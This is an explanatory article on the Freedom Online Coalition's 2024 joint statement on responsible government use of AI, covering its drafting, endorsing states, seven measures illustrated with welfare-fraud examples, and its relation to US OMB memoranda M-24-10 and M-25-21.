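# The Freedom Online Coalition's 2024 Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies

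## What is the statement, and which states endorsed it?

The Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies is a non-binding declaration on how governments should develop, buy and use artificial intelligence. The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC), a group of about 40 governments that promotes human rights online, published it on 23 September 2024. The members call on governments to take seven measures, including assessing a system's risks before using it and setting conditions for outside suppliers. Most of the measures concern high-risk AI, the statement's term for systems that affect human rights or safety. The United States, which proposed the text and led the drafting, left the coalition in 2026.

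### How the coalition works

Fifteen governments started the FOC in The Hague in December 2011, and it had 30 members by 2018 (Freedom Online Coalition, 2018). Members share information, coordinate their diplomats at the United Nations and elsewhere, and issue public statements. Any country with a good human rights record may apply to join. The coalition's secretariat, the Support Unit, first assesses the applicant's record, partly using reports from outside groups such as Freedom House.

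These rules come from the terms of reference that the Freedom Online Coalition (2023) adopted while the United States was chair. One government chairs the coalition for a year and may serve a second. The chair draws up the annual programme, handles applications, and decides whether a proposed statement goes ahead. It is advised by a Steering Committee made up of volunteers from at most a third of the membership, plus the previous and next chairs. The United States chaired in 2023, the Netherlands in 2024 and Estonia in 2025, so work on the AI statement started under one chair and finished under another.

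People from outside government take part in the coalition through its Advisory Network. The network has up to 30 members from civil society, business, universities and technical organisations, who serve unpaid two-year terms, with no more than two in a row. Under the current *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Terms of Reference* (2026), it can advise the governments on its own initiative or at their request, suggest topics for statements and comment on drafts. The governments must acknowledge its advice within two working days and give it "due consideration", but only they make the decisions. Task forces, often led jointly by governments and outside organisations, do the specialist work. In 2024 Germany and ICNL, a non-profit legal organisation, led the task force on AI and human rights.

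A joint statement is a text that the coalition issues in the name of all its members. A footnote to the minutes of October 2023, *Steering Committee Meeting #9* (2024), sets out the procedure:

1. A government that wants a statement approaches the chair.
2. The chair approves the project.
3. That government, the "penholder", writes a draft.
4. The first draft goes to the Steering Committee, the other members and the Advisory Network for at least seven days.
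5. A second draft goes to the members and the network.
6. The Steering Committee signs off the final draft.
7. The members receive it under a "silence procedure", normally of fifteen days.

Under a silence procedure, the text passes unless a member objects in writing and explains why. If the members cannot agree, the penholder may still publish it, but only on behalf of the governments that opt in, and must list them.

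The *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024) is a political commitment, not a treaty. The members place it among "non-legally binding instruments" such as the AI principles of the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies. They write that "we are committed to integrating responsible AI practices into our policies and procedures". The statement introduces its seven measures with the words "We call on governments to", which address all governments, not just members. Human rights treaties still bind the states that have joined them, but the statement adds no legal duties. It also creates no supervisory body and no duty to report, so a member that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment in front of its partners.

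### From an American proposal to a coalition text

The coalition, which then had 32 members, had already addressed AI in its 2020 *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. That statement focused on repression, especially through facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, and on automated content moderation. It also called for impact assessments and effective remedies when public bodies use AI, but gave little detail on how an agency should provide either.

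The United States proposed a more practical text. On 20 September 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told an FOC meeting in New York that the United States wanted to use the coalition to develop a pledge on how governments buy AI. A week later, according to the minutes published as *Steering Committee Meeting #8* (2024), American officials told the Steering Committee that the idea came from domestic work on how federal agencies should buy AI in a way that respects rights, and that the pledge would not cover defence.

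Two of the questions bear on what the statement later became. Denmark asked how a government with no AI policy of its own could carry out such a pledge. The Americans answered that the lack of national policies was a further reason to make the pledge. The Netherlands suggested talking first to the coalition's EU members, since the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, was active in the same field. The Americans replied that there might not be time before the first draft. After the call they moved the target date to early 2024, which also proved too soon.

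The White House publicly announced the plan on 1 November 2023, in a list of AI initiatives timed to Vice President Kamala Harris's visit to Britain for the AI Safety Summit. It said the State Department intended to work with the FOC, then "of 38 countries", on a pledge about government development, procurement and use of AI. The pledge would be "building on" draft guidance for federal agencies, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to those agencies, was releasing for public comment at the same time. The announcement is therefore direct evidence of the text's American origin.

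The Netherlands took over the chair in January 2024 and had made AI governance one of its priorities, as the Freedom Online Coalition (2023) reported from a planning meeting in Geneva. The United States continued to lead the drafting. It had shown a draft to participants at a workshop held by the Task Force on AI and Human Rights in Berlin in December 2023, and it worked their comments into a "zero draft" for the Steering Committee. According to the minutes of the committee's call on 27 March 2024, *Steering Committee Meeting #3* (2024), the United States still expected a substantial rewrite because the EU's AI Act, a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and the Council of Europe's AI convention had all advanced in the meantime. It also asked the other members what a pledge would add and whether the document should take another form, such as a joint statement.

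By June, the United States was aiming to publish in September, around the UN's Summit of the Future. The first full draft, still titled a pledge, was open to members and the Advisory Network until 19 August. By the committee's call on 28 August, recorded in *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #8 2024* (2025), the second draft was titled a "Joint Statement", and members had until 2 September to mark it up. The minutes record no reason for the new title, and the published text still refers to "the scope of this pledge" and ends with "we pledge to develop and use AI responsibly".

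Blinken's 2023 proposal was about procurement, while the final text covers the whole life of a system, from design to decommissioning. The exclusion also grew, from defence to the broader category of "national security purposes".

In its announcement, *FOC Issues Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies*, the coalition described the text as the product of consultation with the member states, the Advisory Network and the task force. The minutes support this as far as procedure is concerned, showing that outsiders could comment in Berlin and again in the summer. They do not record what the Advisory Network proposed or how much of it the Americans accepted.

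### The launch in New York

The Netherlands hosted the launch on 23 September 2024, at a ministerial meeting titled "AI for Humanity" held alongside the UN General Assembly. *FOC UNGA 79 Ministerial Side-Event* (2024), the coalition's account of the day, reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, opened by arguing that protecting human rights does not hold back economic growth. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sat on the panel with two leaders of civil society organisations and a policy official from the AI company Anthropic. Officials from Germany, Georgia, France and Ghana spoke afterwards.

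Blinken announced the statement, which he said spells out how governments can buy and use AI while protecting rights, safety and privacy (*Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Freedom Online Coalition Ministerial Event*, 2024). He said "All of us should move swiftly to implement these principles" and asked the members to encourage governments outside the coalition to do the same. He set no deadline and did not promise any specific step by the United States. He presented the statement as the latest in a series that included the UN resolution on AI that the United States had put forward that year and the Council of Europe convention, which it had signed a few weeks before.

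### The endorsing states

The text opens with "We, the member countries of the Freedom Online Coalition" and carries no signatures, so the list of endorsing states has to come from somewhere else. The best source is the media note with which the State Department released the text on the day of the launch. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, keeps an unofficial copy of the note, with the text of the Freedom Online Coalition (2024) below it. The note names 40 member states:

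| Region | States |
|---|---|
| Europe (24) | Austria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Americas (6) | Argentina, Canada, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, United States |
| Asia and the Pacific (6) | Australia, Japan, Maldives, Mongolia, New Zealand, Republic of Korea |
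| Africa (4) | Cabo Verde, Ghana, Kenya, Tunisia |

The number matches the coalition's minutes. In July 2024, the Support Unit told the Steering Committee that Slovenia had joined as the 40th member (*FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #7 2024*, 2025).

Some sources give other totals because the coalition kept growing. It had 38 members when the White House announced the pledge, and Cabo Verde and Slovenia brought it to 40. Blinken cited 41 at the launch, and by 18 December 2024 the Canadian foreign ministry counted 42, in *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement on the future of the multistakeholder* (2024). That last figure dates from three months after the statement came out, so it doesn't show how many states endorsed it.

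It is unclear whether Colombia counts as an endorser. The coalition welcomed it as the 41st member at the launch event, but it is not on the State Department's list. Colombia was arguably one of "the member countries" on the day of publication, and its technology minister spoke at the event in favour of responsible AI. But its application was still before the Steering Committee when comments on the second draft closed, and there is no sign that it had any part in agreeing the text. A careful count is therefore 40 states, with Colombia noted as a member that joined as the statement was published.

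### What endorsement through membership means

For each of the 40, endorsement means that the government belonged to the coalition and did not stop the text. The coalition's rules reserve the form "on behalf of the FOC" for statements that reach consensus. Its general rules on decisions also allow a secret vote when a silence procedure fails, but the minutes from before and after the launch mention no vote on this text. The consensus is still meaningful, because any member could have objected during the silence procedure and forced the United States to publish the statement with a list of names. By contrast, the coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) was issued only on behalf of "the undersigned members" and one observer.

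The list of endorsers is weak evidence about any single state, because a silence procedure counts a government that doesn't object as endorsing, whether or not it read the statement. A state also didn't need its own AI policy to be listed, as the US reply to Denmark showed.

The work was also unevenly spread. Ten governments sat on the Steering Committee in 2024, including the Netherlands as chair. Ghana was the only one from outside Europe and North America. At the year's first meeting, Estonia complained that members from the global South were underrepresented in the coalition's bodies (*Steering Committee Meeting #1*, 2024). All 40 members could comment on the drafts, but the minutes do not identify which ones did.

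A government's place on the list of endorsers does not certify its conduct. At the July 2024 meeting, while the first draft was out for comment, the Steering Committee discussed reports of an internet shutdown in Kenya, and the United States suggested that recent events in Tunisia might also deserve discussion. The Dutch embassy in Kenya had described the shutdown as a single incident. The Support Unit pointed out that the rules offered no intermediate steps before a procedure to end a country's membership. Kenya and Tunisia both remained members and are among the 40 endorsing states.

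Members do have a general duty to report on internet freedom through the Universal Periodic Review, the UN's regular examination of each state's human rights record. Even this reporting was barely in operation in 2024. At the same July meeting, the Support Unit was proposing a first trial, with Italy as the only participant.

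## What does it ask governments to do?

Several of the seven measures apply only to high-risk AI. The Freedom Online Coalition notes in the footnote defining the term that effects on human rights or safety may be more likely in healthcare, law enforcement and justice, and public benefits. The footnote sets no minimum severity, so on a literal reading even a slight effect on someone's rights is enough to make a system high-risk. The members didn't define "AI system", so each government can decide which of its software the measures cover.

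An invented example helps show what the measures involve. A benefits agency wants to buy a tool that flags possible fraud for its staff to investigate. Of the agency's 100,000 claims, 1% are fraudulent. The tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
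| All claims | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

About 86% of the flagged claims are honest (4,950 of 5,750). Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the fraud does. That share depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 3% of claims were fraudulent, about 67% of the flagged claims would be honest.

### International obligations

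Under the first measure, governments should design, buy, use and retire AI systems in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international law. This applies without qualification to all AI systems, high-risk or not. The measure adds little to states' existing treaty duties, but it is useful because it rules out the excuse that a decision made with software falls outside human rights law.

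For the benefits agency, the relevant rights include social security, privacy and equal treatment. If the agency cuts off an honest person's income because the tool flagged them, it can't defend itself by blaming the tool.

### Assessment before use

Before using a high-risk system, governments should identify and address its risks to human rights, equity, fairness and safety, case by case. This is meant to reveal harmful systems before anyone loses money or liberty because of them. Governments should not deploy a system if its risks are "incompatible with the protection of international human rights".

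The contents of the assessment are optional. The members list things it "may include", such as the system's purpose and benefits, the ways it could fail, the quality of its data, tests in realistic conditions and audits for discriminatory bias. A government could skip the bias audit and still say it had done an assessment.

An agency that followed the whole list would start from the table above and ask whether finding 800 frauds justifies investigating 4,950 honest people. It would involve claimants in the assessment. It would also consider how the tool could fail when used by its staff, who may rush if they suddenly have 5,750 cases to investigate.

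A government following the statement would then check the data. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because its data falsely showed that they had emigrated, according to the audit reported in Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). HMRC was short of experienced staff and had dropped a check against payroll tax records. The auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

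A bias audit needs a definition of fairness, and the members don't give one. Suppose half of the agency's claims come from a group with a fraud rate of 0.5% and half from a group with a rate of 1.5%. The tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in both groups, which seems fair. But about 93% of the flagged claims in the low-fraud group are honest, compared with about 80% in the other group. To make those two figures equal, the agency would have to let the tool's error rates differ between the groups.

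Amsterdam had to make this kind of choice when it built Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications, and it decided to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes an assessment that covered most of the coalition's list. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data, and the model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. It also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

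In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, which human reviewers also assessed. The bias came back in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at picking the right ones. The city ended the pilot that November. The earlier tests had missed the problem, which is good evidence for testing in real conditions. The coalition's text, though, includes pilots only as an option governments may consider.

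### Monitoring during use

The statement asks governments to monitor AI systems in use for declining performance and for changes in their effects on people. Governments should give users and outsiders a way to report faults, and should correct those faults. They should stop using a system "as soon as is practicable" if its risks exceed "an acceptable level" and attempts to reduce them haven't worked well enough.

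Such harm can arise even if nobody changes the software. Suppose more claimants take jobs with irregular pay, and the agency's tool starts to flag 8% of honest claims instead of 5%. The number of honest people under suspicion rises from 4,950 to 7,920. Without monitoring, the agency would notice only that it had more cases to investigate.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an automated tool to flag high-risk housing benefit claims, and the tool was much less accurate in use than in its pilot. In the pilot, 64% of the claims it flagged had the wrong payment. Over the next three years, 34% to 37% did, according to official figures reported in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). More than 200,000 people faced checks on claims that were correct.

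Whether that was "acceptable" depends on what one counts. In 2021–22 the reviews saved £2.71 for every pound spent on them, so an official who looked only at the money had reason to continue. The coalition's measures would not apply to the tool because it used no AI or machine learning, even though a claimant who gets a call from an investigator has the same experience whether or not the tool uses AI.

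### Staff training

The joint statement calls on governments to train the people who work with an AI system to understand its limits, interpret its output and deal with automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Without that scrutiny, the software can in effect make the decision even when a person formally reviews it. The statement doesn't specify how much training is enough, only that it should be "adequate" and allow "appropriate degrees" of assessment.

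The most important fact to teach investigators at the benefits agency is that only about one flag in seven is right. An investigator who doesn't know this may treat the flag itself as evidence and read an ordinary gap in someone's paperwork as a sign of fraud.

Knowledge alone may not be enough for staff to challenge an automated recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that staff may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to challenge it. They also need the authority to disagree, which the coalition's training measure doesn't mention.

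In experiments reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. The agency's investigators would wrongly uphold about 445 of the 4,950 false flags at the public's rate, or about 190 at the cadets' rate. This is only a rough illustration, because the task was different and the cadets differ from the public in more than their training. Both groups were also more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, so training that only teaches distrust could lead the agency to miss some of the 800 frauds it would otherwise catch.

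Human review also seems to be a weak safeguard against discrimination. European Commission researchers had recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the participants followed the recommendations just as often when the AI was not designed to be fair as when it was.

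### Public communication

The statement asks governments to publish their "available" policies on protecting human rights in their use of AI. Because this covers only available policies, a government without one isn't asked here to write one. Governments should also set up processes for disclosing high-risk uses, since people can't question a system they don't know about, and should seek and use public feedback. People should be able to opt out of AI-enabled decisions "when appropriate".

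The benefits agency could meet the disclosure part with an entry in a public register. Amsterdam published one for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry describes the data behind the model, the bias analysis, and an employee's check of the flagged applications.

A register entry can still mislead. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The entry says that Avola makes no decisions automatically and that the caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may over-rely on a tool that they think simply applies the law. It analyses this risk but does not measure how often the problem occurs.

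How much a government discloses also depends on which uses of AI it considers worth disclosing. In October 2026 a British MP asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The DWP replied that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both can be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation. But someone who read only the DWP's answer would learn little about AI's part in deciding whose claim gets checked. The UK is one of the 40 endorsing states, but the coalition's wording doesn't make clear how much it should have disclosed.

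The duty to "seek out and incorporate feedback" also has limits, because a government can meet it and still reject the main objection. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, and dropped some variables from its model, including age, in response. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

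A fraud detection tool is probably the clearest case where a government would consider an opt-out inappropriate, because people committing fraud would opt out. Much of the statement's wording follows US guidance, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which explicitly exempts such tools from its opt-out requirement.

### Remedy

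When an AI system has harmed someone, governments should provide "timely human consideration and effective remedy, if appropriate". They should have clear procedures that state who is responsible and how long each step takes. They should also tell people when an AI system leads to an adverse decision affecting their rights or safety, and give them the information they need to challenge it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when errors go uncorrected. The national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

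The benefits agency would need enough staff to handle appeals from a large share of 4,950 honest people. It would also have to decide when its duty to notify begins. If a flag suspends someone's payments, that is plainly an adverse action. If it only queues the claim for review, the agency could argue that nothing adverse has happened yet. It could also argue that any later decision came from an investigator, not from the AI system, so no notice is due even then. For the measure to work, a government would have to rule out both arguments in its own rules.

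The DWP could also reduce the harm by not suspending payments just because a claim has been flagged. The Guardian reported that by January 2024 it had stopped routinely doing this, after claimants and elected representatives complained about a different, AI-based fraud detector.

The words "if appropriate" are odd here because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most endorsing states, already requires an effective remedy for violations of the rights it protects. A non-binding statement can't weaken that duty. The qualifier probably makes more sense for lesser harms, where an apology or a corrected record might be enough.

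### Procurement

Governments often buy AI systems from companies and may know little about how the systems work. The last measure is for governments to build the other six into their purchasing as "necessary preconditions, as appropriate". A precondition that applies only where appropriate isn't strictly necessary. The detailed steps are again ones that a government "may" take.

One step is to obtain documentation such as model, data and system cards. A model card briefly describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A data card gives similar information about a dataset, and a system card covers the whole product, including any safeguards around the model. Another step is to ask where the data came from and what has happened to it since (its provenance).

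The provenance of a fraud tool's training data can be decisive. If the supplier trained the tool on past investigations, it has learned from the claims investigators chose to examine and from any mistakes they made. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher whose lab Amsterdam consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more errors with one ethnic group, Smart Check could wrongly learn that the group commits more fraud.

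The members also suggest that governments test whether a system performs as its supplier says in the setting where they will use it. The invented tool gets 94,850 of the 100,000 claims right, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as about 95% accurate. But a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. The agency should instead ask how many of the tool's flags are right, and check the answer on the claims it handles.

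Other suggestions are to monitor the system after signing the contract, to reward suppliers for improving it, and to look at human and labour rights along the supply chain, which could include the conditions of the workers who labelled the training data. A buyer has the most influence before it signs, so an agency that doesn't ask for test access or documentation before then may be unable to get them later.

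### Who decides what is acceptable?

The members don't specify who decides when a system's risks become "incompatible" with human rights or exceed "an acceptable level". The agency that wants the system will probably decide, and may already have paid for it.

Governments could disagree about whether it is acceptable that 86% of flagged claims are honest, and all could say that they follow the statement. One might accept this because each flag leads only to a quick check of documents. Another might reject it because each flag stops a family's income. A third might suspend the payments and still call the risk acceptable.

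The statement also does not specify what governments should compare an AI system with. Amsterdam's tests found that its human caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and the city returned to those caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. That's a fair question, though a model can repeat the same error across every claim in a city. Amsterdam did at least have an identifiable decision-maker in Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, who announced the end of the pilot in the council chamber and later explained the decision there.

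A smaller problem is that the assessment measure covers "high-risk contexts" and the monitoring measure covers "high-impact contexts", but the statement defines only "high-risk". The members may have meant the same thing by both. Under this wording, a government could assess a system as high-risk and then decide that it isn't high-impact enough to monitor.

The statement sets no deadline for any of this. No body reviews compliance and no government has to report on it, so no one is likely to resolve these ambiguities authoritatively.

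Loose wording is defensible because it had to work for 40 states. The members describe the measures as common practices whose implementation "can vary across nations depending on legal frameworks and systems". A wrongly flagged claimant might go to a court in one country and an ombudsman in another. A fixed limit on errors would also work badly across different uses, because a hospital may accept many false alarms to catch a cancer. These are good reasons not to write a single number into the text, but weaker reasons not to ask each government to name an official to set and publish the limit, which any of the 40 legal systems could presumably accommodate.

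### The exclusion of national security

The members write that the pledge doesn't apply to some areas, "such as" AI for national security purposes, that "are best addressed through separate processes". They don't define national security, and "such as" suggests that it is only one example, so a government might claim that other areas are exempt too.

The exclusion probably removes most military uses, such as choosing targets, and much of what intelligence agencies do. Its effect on surveillance is less clear, because the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. The measures cover police who use facial recognition to find a burglar, and the footnote names law enforcement as a likely high-risk area. If the same police use the same cameras against suspected terrorists, their government could say that the measures no longer apply. The benefits agency's tool could also fall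 partly outside the measures if an intelligence service used the tool's flags to look for terrorist financing.

The national security exclusion fits poorly with the rest of the text. The members warn about the use of AI for "repression or arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", and they give surveillance as an example of government use where the risks are particularly acute. Governments that spy on critics and journalists commonly justify it on national security grounds. The exclusion therefore weakens the measures in some of the cases the warning is about, though it doesn't make unlawful surveillance lawful.

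There are arguments for the statement's exception for national security. A security service can't disclose every system it uses or notify every person it watches without undermining its work. Many states have special courts or parliamentary committees to oversee that work. Some members might also have blocked a text that covered their armed forces, leaving no agreed measures even for hospitals and benefits offices. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also makes an exception for national security.

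In a separate process, the coalition's then 36 members also issued the *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). The principles address internet controls, the use of AI with video surveillance to identify and track people without a proper legal basis, and the use of big data to target groups such as journalists and dissidents. They allow for secrecy on security grounds but don't exclude national security as a whole. However, they are also voluntary and don't cover military AI.

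A broader statement on AI followed in June 2025, backed by fewer states. In it, 24 members and one observer of the Freedom Online Coalition called on governments and companies not to develop, deploy or export AI systems that can predictably be used to undermine human rights, including through arbitrary and unlawful surveillance. It contains no exclusion for national security.

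## How does it relate to US federal AI policy?

Much of the statement's text comes from M-24-10, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to US federal agencies on 28 March 2024, six months before the coalition published its measures. Agencies had to follow the memorandum, which set a deadline and required responsible officials and public reporting. Almost none of these features appear in the coalition's statement.

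### What M-24-10 required

OMB based the memorandum on the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act, and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110). The memorandum governed agencies' own use of AI and gave the public no new rights, so a person harmed by an agency's system probably couldn't sue just because the agency had ignored it.

The strictest rules covered rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that has a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, opportunities or access to important services. Safety-impacting AI can significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The coalition's definition of high-risk AI is wider because it has neither of these tests.

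OMB also listed purposes that it presumed to fall into these categories, including running electrical grids, predicting reoffending, screening tenants and detecting fraud in government services. The invented benefits agency's fraud tool would therefore have been presumed rights-impacting. Every agency had to have a Chief AI Officer, and only that officer could decide otherwise, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system.

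For both kinds of AI, agencies had to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have it reviewed by someone who hadn't helped develop it. Once the system was running, they had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, train its operators, and describe it publicly in plain language. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to look for and reduce discrimination, consult affected communities, notify people of adverse decisions, and offer human review and an opt-out.

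Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow these practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant a single extension of up to a year. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

### How closely the texts match

In most of its measures, the Freedom Online Coalition kept OMB's phrasing and changed a few words around it.

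| Subject | Words in both texts | What the coalition changed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | "both in isolation and as a result of human users" | Almost nothing; "AI" became "AI system" |
| Affected stakeholders | "will be most impacted by the" | Added their "meaningful participation" |
| Data provenance | "provenance of any data used to train, fine-tune, or operate" | Added how the data is stored and retained |
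| Data breadth | "sufficient breadth to address the range of real-world inputs" | Added inaccurate data to the problems to address |
| Testing | "as well as components that rely on it" | Dropped the advice not to use AI that fails its tests |
| Monitoring | "functionality and to detect changes in the" | Added effects on equity and fairness |
| Stopping use | "where mitigation strategies do not sufficiently reduce risk" | "Rights" became "human rights" |
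| Training | "effectively manage risks from the use of AI" | Added human rights impacts; dropped the duty to repeat the training |
| Notice | "results in an adverse decision or action" | Dropped the examples, such as a denial of benefits |
| Opt-out | "AI-enabled decisions" | Dropped the explicit human alternative |
| Remedy | "timely human consideration and" | "Potential remedy" became "effective remedy" |
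| Procurement | "incentivize the continuous improvement of procured AI" | Added checks on human and labour rights |

The joint statement borrowed from US federal policy, as the White House had announced in 2023 that it would. Its passage on testing even keeps the US wording "the AI", where the coalition usually wrote "AI system".

The statement's odd phrase "effective remedy, if appropriate" probably comes from OMB's "potential remedy, if appropriate", which makes sense for an agency's appeals process. The drafters seem to have replaced "potential" with "effective", the term used in human rights treaties, and kept "if appropriate".

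The coalition took the vague phrase "acceptable level" of risk from OMB, but left out the rules that gave agencies more guidance. OMB didn't define the phrase either, but agencies were not supposed to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks, and someone outside the project had to check this.

The statement's biggest change from OMB memo M-24-10 is that it requires less. M-24-10 tells agencies what an assessment "must" document, while the statement lists what it "may include". The exception is procurement, where the coalition's hedged preconditions are slightly stricter than OMB's advice on buying AI, which consisted only of recommendations.

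M-24-10 also set clearer limits on its national security exclusions than the joint statement, which leaves its exclusion undefined. M-24-10 excluded AI that forms part of a "National Security System", a category defined in US law, and exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

### What the drafters left out and added

The statement has no deadline, inventory requirement or waiver procedure. Its footnote names three sectors likely to be high-risk, while OMB had two long lists of specific uses. The lack of an inventory requirement is perhaps the most serious omission, because without a published list, outsiders can't tell which systems a government should have assessed. Most US agencies had to publish a list of their AI uses every year and, from 2024, mark the ones that affected rights or safety.

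Leaving out waivers doesn't make the statement stricter than the US policy, because a government following the statement can skip an optional step, such as the bias audit, without a waiver. A US agency that wanted to skip a required practice needed a written reason, had to tell OMB within 30 days and normally had to publish a summary.

Some of the US policy would have been hard to extend to other members, since the coalition can't give them orders. But the members could have asked each government to keep a public inventory of its AI uses and set its own deadline.

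The statement's main addition to M-24-10 is its first measure, on international law. M-24-10 relies mostly on US law, including its rules against discrimination. The statement's bias audit names sexuality and gender identity, while M-24-10 refers to groups protected by federal law. The supply-chain checks in the procurement measure are also new, and refer to standards from the International Labour Organization, the UN and the OECD. But the statement drops OMB's advice to consider the energy use and carbon emissions of the AI services that agencies buy.

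The statement's procurement measure follows the brief advice on buying AI in M-24-10. OMB released a fuller memorandum on the subject, M-24-18, in October 2024, after the statement was published.

### The Trump administration's replacement

M-24-10's minimum practices were in force for four months after the December deadline. On 3 April 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, signed M-25-21, which replaced the memorandum. President Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order, but the two acts of Congress were still law, and one of them, the AI in Government Act, required OMB to issue guidance.

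Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the two categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to services, health or safety. Agencies must still test such systems before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train operators, provide human oversight, offer human review and appeals, and take public feedback. They had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document this, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

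These rules are firmer than the coalition's in some respects. An agency must compare the AI's expected benefits with its existing process, a step the statement doesn't include. A reviewer who wasn't involved in development must comment on the assessment, and a specific person must sign to accept the risk, so each decision has someone identifiable responsible for it. However, Vought encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the AI project's success, who may not be the best judge of its dangers.

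The seven minimum practices in M-25-21 drop two of the coalition's protections, the duty to notify people of an adverse AI-assisted decision and the duty to offer an opt-out. Both ideas appear only in the rules for pilots. An agency may exempt a small, temporary pilot from the minimum practices if its Chief AI Officer approves and, "when possible", people receive notice and can choose whether to take part. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption is still risky because pilots such as Amsterdam's can involve real applicants.

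*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the wider change as a move from preventing discrimination in advance to offering appeals afterwards. This is broadly right, since M-25-21 has no counterpart to the earlier requirement to test for disparities between demographic groups, but agencies must still document possible harm to civil rights and any plans to reduce it.

The test for granting a waiver is word for word the same in both memoranda, though Langevin also argues that M-25-21 makes waivers easier to get. The rules loosened at an earlier step, when an agency decides whether a system counts as high-impact. Under M-24-10, OMB's list of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The list in M-25-21 covers only AI that is already a principal basis for a decision, and "an appropriate agency official" can now take a system off the list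 by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing.

OMB also changed the rules for buying AI. M-25-22, issued the same day as M-25-21, replaced M-24-18 and put more weight on competition and American-made AI. In December 2025, OMB told agencies in M-26-04 how to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI", which lets them buy only large language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The coalition's procurement measure also covers bias, but in the sense of discrimination against people, while the order is mainly about the political slant of a model's answers.

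### Are agencies following the rules?

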